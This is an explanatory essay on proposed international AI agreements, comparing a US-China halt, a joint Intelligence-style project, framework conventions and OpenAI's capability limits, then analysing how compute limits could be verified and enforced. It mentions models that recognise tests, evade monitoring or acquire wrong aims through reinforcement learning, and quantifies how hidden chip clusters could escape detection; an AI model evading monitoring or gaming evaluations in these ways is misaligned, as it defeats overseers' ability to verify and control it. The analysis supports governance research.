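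Countries cooperated much less during COVID-19. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but the authorities held the results back until a team in Shanghai published them without permission. Companies began designing vaccines within days. By April, around 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and COVAX, an international scheme for sharing them, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021.

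When scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned travellers from the region. A government that expects such treatment has a reason not to report a new variant. Countries that agree to report AI accidents would have a similar reason to hide them if reporting led to lost customers or new export controls.

Governments tried to do better with the WHO Pandemic Agreement. In May 2025, a committee of WHO's member states at the World Health Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and WHO records that the full assembly adopted it on 20 May. The United States took no part. President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO that January, and it left a year later. The agreement is legally binding once in force, but it explicitly denies WHO the power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

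The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, because states have not finished the annex that contains its central bargain. Countries where a dangerous germ appears would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating drug companies would make 20% of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September, they were still discussing which germs the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

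In November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both sides of the bargain (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments hope to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement.

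COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet nearly seven years after it emerged, states are still arguing over who should get what. The Montreal Protocol took effect within 16 months of its signing, with a short list of chemicals and no fund. Its members later added most of what made it successful. If AI negotiators don't have seven years, they would do better to start with a limited agreement and add to it than to settle every question about sharing the benefits first.

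### How advanced AI compares

The scores below run from 0 (makes an agreement difficult) to 2 (makes it easier). They are rough judgements, and adding them up would mean little because a single weakness can ruin a treaty. For example, many states gave up little by accepting the ban on biological weapons, but nobody could check whether they complied.

| Case | Few key actors | Low cost of compliance | Agreement on the danger | Ease of detection | Penalties for staying out |
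|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallpox | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemical weapons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced AI | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

AI scores 2 for the number of actors if only a few companies in the United States and China matter. Kapoor and Narayanan would give it a lower score because rivals catch up within months. A limit that lasted only a year or two might still be useful if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

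The sacrifice an AI agreement requires depends on its terms. A halt would mean giving up much of what AI could do for medicine and the economy, and AI companies, unlike DuPont with CFCs, have no substitute to sell. A rule against letting AI redesign itself without human supervision would require much less sacrifice, at least until supervision became the main thing slowing a company down.

Agreement on the danger may matter most, because it also affects how burdensome compliance seems. If the American and Chinese governments thought that racing would probably destroy them, AI would resemble the ozone problem. If they see a modest risk and huge benefits, it is more like climate change. AI scores 1 on agreement because governments still disagree about which view is right.

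People who want to limit large training runs think violations of an AI agreement would be relatively easy to detect, because big data centres are hard to hide. Detection would be harder if dangerous progress can come from better methods on fewer chips.

There is no binding global AI agreement, so no country is penalized for staying out of one. An agreement could give members access to advanced chips and deny it to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol used a fund to attract countries and a trade ban to penalize those that stayed out. That would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

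## What a worldwide arrangement would contain

People who want a worldwide agreement on AI disagree about what it should limit, who should set the limits, and whether the aim is to stop advanced AI or to build it carefully. The states that agreed on the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, knew which chemicals they wanted to get rid of. Most proposals for an AI agreement resemble one of four designs.

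| Design | Who joins first | What it limits | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | The United States and China | Large training runs and some research | A council of those two, which can grow | When superintelligence can be made safe |
| A joint project | The United States and eight allies | Leading AI built outside the project | Members, with votes weighted by investment | New terms within five years of success, or by 2045 |
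| A framework convention | Any willing state | Little at first, more in later protocols | Regular meetings of all members | No set end |
| Limits among developers | A few companies | How capable new AI may be | Not settled | Limits loosen as safety improves |

### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wrote in November 2025. A conference version followed in July 2026. The four researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

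The plan starts with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and no one else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore have to bring in the rest of the world, by offering security and access to computing for permitted uses, or by imposing sanctions. The United States and China would form an Executive Council and could add other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the council can alter the terms quickly.

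The central rule limits the compute used to train a model. Training a model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without approval. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would reach the lower threshold in about eight months, and 100 chips would reach the upper one in the same time. Leading developers have hundreds of thousands of chips.

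These thresholds are low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, used about four times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Under a low limit, even small groups of chips would matter, and 100 chips fit in a small room. Governments would therefore have to find existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones as factories make them. Monitors would first determine whether the chips in a facility were running existing models or training new ones. The plan depends on how reliably they could tell the difference and whether anyone could hide a facility from them.

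Limiting compute is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model trained with 10^24 operations three years from now would be as good as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 today. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. If researchers found a way to train powerful models on home computers, for example, tracking chips would be almost useless.

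The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan because it could reach university laboratories and scientific journals, while the compute limit mainly affects companies with large data centres. Scher and colleagues say they have kept the ban narrow. They would enforce it partly through interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

People could keep using existing AI. This concession matters more now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, but AI already does some of that work with little supervision. A government that signed now would have to decide whether "existing AI" included models that could help people break the agreement. Scher and colleagues warned that such advances could make their plan less effective.

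They acknowledge that the world would also go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also admit that governments don't currently have the will to sign. But if governments did sign and comply, the plan would end the race instead of just making it more orderly.

### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

In 1964, 11 countries set up Intelsat to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and initially held about 61% of the organisation. Under permanent terms that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

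In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would build advanced AI in a similar way. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would later build superintelligence. MacAskill is sure that many of his details are wrong, but he thinks a concrete plan should be ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

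The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, where most leading chips are made, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. China could join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to allow that.

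| Who holds the shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that stop training leading models themselves | 10% |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the shares, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and whether to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision. But companies can buy shares without getting votes. If they bought all of the 23% they can buy and those shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement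 of five other founders to make a major decision.

Members would ban the training of leading models outside the project. MacAskill wants this monopoly mainly because a developer with no close rival can slow down. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI starts improving itself. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay one or more companies to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they otherwise would. This would bring AGI sooner, and MacAskill says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over its development. MIRI's plan, which is also meant to make AI safer, would instead limit the size of training runs.

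MacAskill also wants to stop the United States from taking the project over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. The largest member might still find a way around these safeguards, and the concentration of power is one of MacAskill's main worries about the idea.

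The project would end the race among its members but might not end the race with China. A country that stayed outside and stopped training leading models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some shares in the project. Half of the 10% set aside for such countries would be divided equally and half by population, so if every country qualified, China would receive roughly 1% of the project. China would have to give up its own leading models and depend on a project in which the United States had a majority. If it refused, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members, but it might decide to race anyway.

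Washington's reasons to join are also uncertain. The allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that make the chips. MacAskill concedes that many such threats are very unrealistic today. He thinks that would change if the allies came to believe AGI was close and that whoever built it could leave them powerless.

### A convention first and limits later

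Under both plans, governments would have to settle nearly everything before they start. With a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims, regular meetings, a small permanent staff and a duty to report. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific obligations. A protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, so a reluctant country can join the convention and decide on the protocols later.

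The method has been quick in some cases and slow in others. States signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 that required almost nothing, and agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two and a half years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect in 2005. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003, and its first protocol, on smuggling, took effect in 2018. The speed depended more on how much the protocols demanded, and of whom, than on the conventions.

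Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote if they can't agree unanimously, and the new limit binds all of them without another round of ratification. They need a formal amendment only to add new chemicals. An AI protocol could let members change a training threshold in the same way, which would matter a great deal because a threshold can be out of date within a year. However, the United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of other countries decide how much compute they may use.

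One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in 2024. The convention requires countries to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it mostly excludes research on unreleased systems, and countries need not apply it to national security. It therefore leaves out most of the concerns about an AI that improves itself inside a company.

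*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also puts broad membership first. It was written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference by a group of experts led jointly by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and a Moscow university. They want a system centred on the United Nations. They think unequal development is one of the main obstacles to cooperation, because countries with little AI have different priorities from countries with a lot.

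The report criticises export controls and "technological blockades", arguing that they have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to work together. This is a problem for the other designs, because MIRI's coalition would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and MacAskill's project would exclude uncooperative countries from AI-related trade. China might accept MIRI's controls, which it would help to run, but it has little reason to accept those of an alliance it did not found.

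A UN-centred system would give more countries a voice, and MacAskill agrees that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the one he proposes. He prefers his own because he thinks it is more feasible and less likely to get stuck in the Security Council, where the veto also blocked the Baruch Plan. Unlike MIRI's plan, a convention is something many governments could sign soon, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run until they had agreed on a protocol.

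### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Developers could agree on limits without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out such a plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

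MIRI mainly fears AI with the wrong aims. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman add that humans might be unable to control even an AI with exactly the right aims if it were far beyond human understanding. On this view, giving AI the right aims would not be enough to make unlimited superintelligence acceptable.

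Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the plan does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had already proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it did not know how to arrange this.

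They do suggest tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that in a text of four tokens, the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, so it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* =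 *N*, the formula is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Researchers usually report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of this number. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The losses below are Pachocki's, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

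| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

A limit might, for example, forbid developers to train a model with a loss below 0.70 until they could show that people were still able to monitor what such a model did. This has an advantage over MIRI's compute threshold because it accounts for better training methods without a ban on research. A more efficient method lowers a model's loss even if the developer uses no more compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis than compute for this reason. Another METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, calls it a natural measure to build limits around.

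### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Loss measures only the first stage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against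 o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could cheat with almost no downside. A limit would make companies want bad test results instead of the usual good ones, and they could change how they train a model so that its loss rose without making it less capable. Even without cheating, loss is hard to compare across companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

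His third objection is that the limit might make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI with the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

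*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Vladimir Ivanov, suggests how much a limit on loss would achieve. Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best of them, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies' models, they would improve about as much in a year under the limit as in six months without it, which would give safety researchers more time. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could no longer improve their models by lowering loss.

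MIRI's threshold would catch some of what a limit on loss misses, because it counts all the compute used in training, including reinforcement learning. But neither limit directly covers the compute a finished model uses to reason about a problem. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that this kind of reasoning was undermining rules based on the scale of pretraining.

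Another problem with using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds people is that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022, when they were much worse at most jobs. A limit therefore can't be based on a person's perplexity, and someone would have to work out separately which abilities go with which level of perplexity.

Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more closely to the actual dangers, but they are harder to make. Models can recognise tests, and outsiders cannot easily confirm a company's estimate of its own research speed. Using several measures together would at least be harder to cheat than using one.

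### Whether to halt or to steer

All of these plans except MIRI's would let the development of more capable AI continue, which Scher and colleagues oppose. They argue that nobody, including a regulator or an international project, knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, so putting better people in charge would not help. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues think no government would accept such odds from a nuclear power station. Altman and Brockman reply in effect that stopping also has drawbacks, since AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks.

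The best arrangement depends largely on how long the safety work will take. If researchers need an extra year, a joint project that can pause for a few months at a time might be enough, and a halt lasting decades would waste an enormous amount. If they need 20 years, short pauses would only delay the disaster. Nobody has a reliable estimate, which is a reason to prefer a plan that can be extended. MIRI's plan can be, as long as the two governments continue to agree. MacAskill's monopoly could also wait, but it would have spent a fortune on bigger training runs, and its investors would expect a return.

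A halt starts with a simpler rule, since inspectors can check compute more easily than safety. Under OpenAI's plan, somebody would have to judge a developer's safeguards at every step. But a halt only postpones that judgement, because the council would eventually have to decide whether it was safe to resume. The council might also have less experience of advanced models to draw on, since the ban would have prevented researchers from building any to study.

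The two approaches also fail differently. If a halt collapsed, the race would resume, but nobody would have built a superintelligence in the meantime. A joint project might fail because it had already built something it could not control, or because one member had seized it. Anyone who thinks the danger is high and that the United States and China could keep an agreement for many years therefore has reason to favour a halt. Someone who expects the agreement to break down early has more reason to want limits that let development continue, because companies and governments would give up less by keeping them.

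## The objection that violations could not be detected or punished

A government that stops training more powerful AI will want proof that its rivals have stopped too, and critics doubt that anyone could provide it. A trained model is a file, and according to *The Closing Window*, the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, so even a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not convince its rivals.

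Cheating could also bring a much larger advantage than it did under earlier treaties. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons never gave it a decisive edge, but a secret AI project might give a country a lasting lead and little reason to fear punishment. In that case, the agreement would have made things worse by holding back only the countries that kept it.

The point about copying applies to finished models. Training a new leading model is harder to hide, because it still takes thousands of specialised chips. Most proposals therefore focus on the chips.

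### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips, and monitoring what the chips in declared data centres do.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at each stage of production and track them to a declared data centre. If a plant refused inspectors, governments could halt its production. China is building its own chip industry, so it would have to admit inspectors too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now because such plants are large and complex.

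Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

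Other estimates of how many chips would escape detection are somewhat lower. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If they found that share of today's 20.2 million, about 300,000 would remain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replying to the claim that countries would simply cheat, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s or their equivalent would escape. None of these figures is reliable, but all are well above zero.

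How much the missing chips matter depends on which training limit they could be used to break. MIRI's plan forbids training with more than 10^24 operations, while proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^27. The times below assume that each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The second column follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
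|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 8 months | 634 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless someone is hiding it | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | High, though a hidden site is possible | 6 hours | 8 months |

Inspectors enforcing the higher limit would mainly need to find sites with tens of thousands of chips. Under MIRI's lower limit, a developer with 1,000 chips could break the rules in less than a month. The lower limit is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it would be much harder to enforce.

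Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, but they point out that a state could generate that much power covertly.

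Inspectors can then visit suspicious sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster, and one does. If the first search wrongly flags 5% of the innocent buildings, inspectors will have to check about 50 of them as well as the real site. At 20 visits a year, that would take about two and a half years. A tip from someone who worked at the site would lead inspectors there much sooner.

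### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they ran | A supplier might have tampered with them, and older chips may need replacing |
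| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with what the operator declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat some of it | Technical problems remain, and inspectors need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
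| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and other sources | Other countries may not believe the evidence |

Inspectors could use the sensors to check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all the time its chips were running. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares 6.9 million chip-hours of permitted work, and inspectors confirm this by rerunning random samples of the work. If power readings suggest the chips were busy all month, 300,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is enough for 5.4 × 10^23 operations, so two such months would allow a training run above MIRI's limit. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their error at a site of this size well below 4%.

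Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could verify compliance if governments fully implemented it, and that several together would compensate for one another's faults. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. But a state that recruited only loyal people and kept them isolated could defeat all three at once. Combining people with equipment gives better protection, because a loyal employee can't change what an independent power meter records.

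### What works now

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and expect the layers that rely on people to need little preparation. They say cheats could probably get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 methods by how close they are to use and reaches a similar conclusion. Governments can already inspect data centres, monitor electricity use, restrict exports and examine cloud companies' billing records. With some engineering, they could keep a register of chips and check where each one is. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could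 do this for less than $1 million over several years.

The methods that would help a worldwide treaty most are further from ready and need more research. They include meters inside chips that count operations, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that stop working without permission. No one has built even a prototype of a chip that starts a large training run only after several governments approve it.

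Ansari cites an estimate that equipment inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, enough of the new chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can insist on this equipment only while a few companies make the leading chips. Ansari thinks this might last until about 2036, or only until about 2032 if other countries catch up quickly.

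The equipment would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left traces that inspectors could find. Ansari recommends this standard, which the IAEA uses for nuclear material. A state's best laboratories could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. A flaw secretly added during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip.

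Inspectors can also use a crude method that works today, which is to have a data centre's chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes declared chips controllable even if every cleverer method fails, but it means nobody can use those chips for medicine, business or anything else. Better equipment would mainly let people keep using existing AI while inspectors check that nobody is training a forbidden model, and governments are much more likely to sign an agreement that allows this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing without other countries' cooperation.

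### Research leaves fewer traces

A ban on research would be much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers experiments of that size effectively undetectable.

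A secret group would still eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It would also need researchers with rare skills, which Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have. Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Such auditors would resemble the resident inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers could earn rewards, as they do from the US financial regulator. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

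Scher expects criminal penalties to deter most people who would otherwise do such research. The paper's informal estimate, which Scher calls speculative, is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

All of this works best if AI research depends on people, and it does so less and less. An AI system that does research has no family to protect and can run in many places at once. Scher notes, however, that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors must first find the computers the systems run on.

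### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, and assesses how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheats defeat the monitoring equipment | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
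| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need less training |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or war make agreement harder | |

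Most of the technical problems are irreversible, unlike most of the political ones. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to track chips before deciding whether to limit AI. Barnett also suggests selling small buyers access to chips in large data centres instead of the chips themselves, so that they can use AI and the chips are no harder to find.

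These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett works for an organisation that wants a halt. Some of the pathways are uncertain. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such training can keep up with the leading models. If it could, limits based on large data centres would be much less effective.

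The effect of better training methods is easier to put into numbers. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a forbidden model needs *M* times as much compute as an unmonitored cluster can supply, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The margin of safety then lasts

*t* = ln *M* / ln *r* years.

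If *M* is 100, the margin lasts 4.2 years at the low rate and 1.1 years at the high one. MIRI's plan lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. A cluster of 16 could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so in this example the forbidden model would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train today.

A larger margin would add little time. If the forbidden model needed 1,000 times what the cluster could supply, the margin would last only 6.3 years at the low rate and 1.7 at the high one. Slowing the research would help more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's gut estimate is that without the 500 most important researchers, training methods would improve at about a third of their current rate. The hundredfold margin would then last three times as long, 12.6 years at the low rate and 3.4 at the high one. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend on the research ban,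 which is the hardest part of the halt to verify.

### Making violations costly

Governments can deter a violation by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. Denying a country AI chips makes a violation unlikely to succeed and also gives the country a reason to join. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy chips from one another but would by default refuse to sell them to non-members.

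Denying a country chips has limits, since smugglers already move them across borders and the country can develop its own. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which export controls that are too strict encourage a rival to build its own industry, while those that are too loose are easy to evade. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would let governments cut off a violator even after the sale. In one design, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal speed. But whoever issued the licences would have enormous power over other countries' economies. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would spread that power, though Ansari says nobody has worked out the details.

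Under the draft treaty, a country suspected of a violation first has five days to explain itself. If its explanation does not settle the matter, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the country to give up chips and call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents these powers as self-defence, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

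The draft's wording would let a single member use force if it had "credible evidence", without waiting for the council to vote. That is dangerous because intelligence can be wrong. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had banned weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could be far worse.

MIRI's team thinks leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would make such threats and mean them. They may be right, but a government that doubted the danger might think those leaders were bluffing. Threats are also most useful against weaker countries. No country could safely use force against the United States or China, so the main penalty either could expect from the other is that the other would end its own restraint. Trade penalties between them would hurt both, so Barrett's doubts about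 whether anyone would believe such threats apply too.

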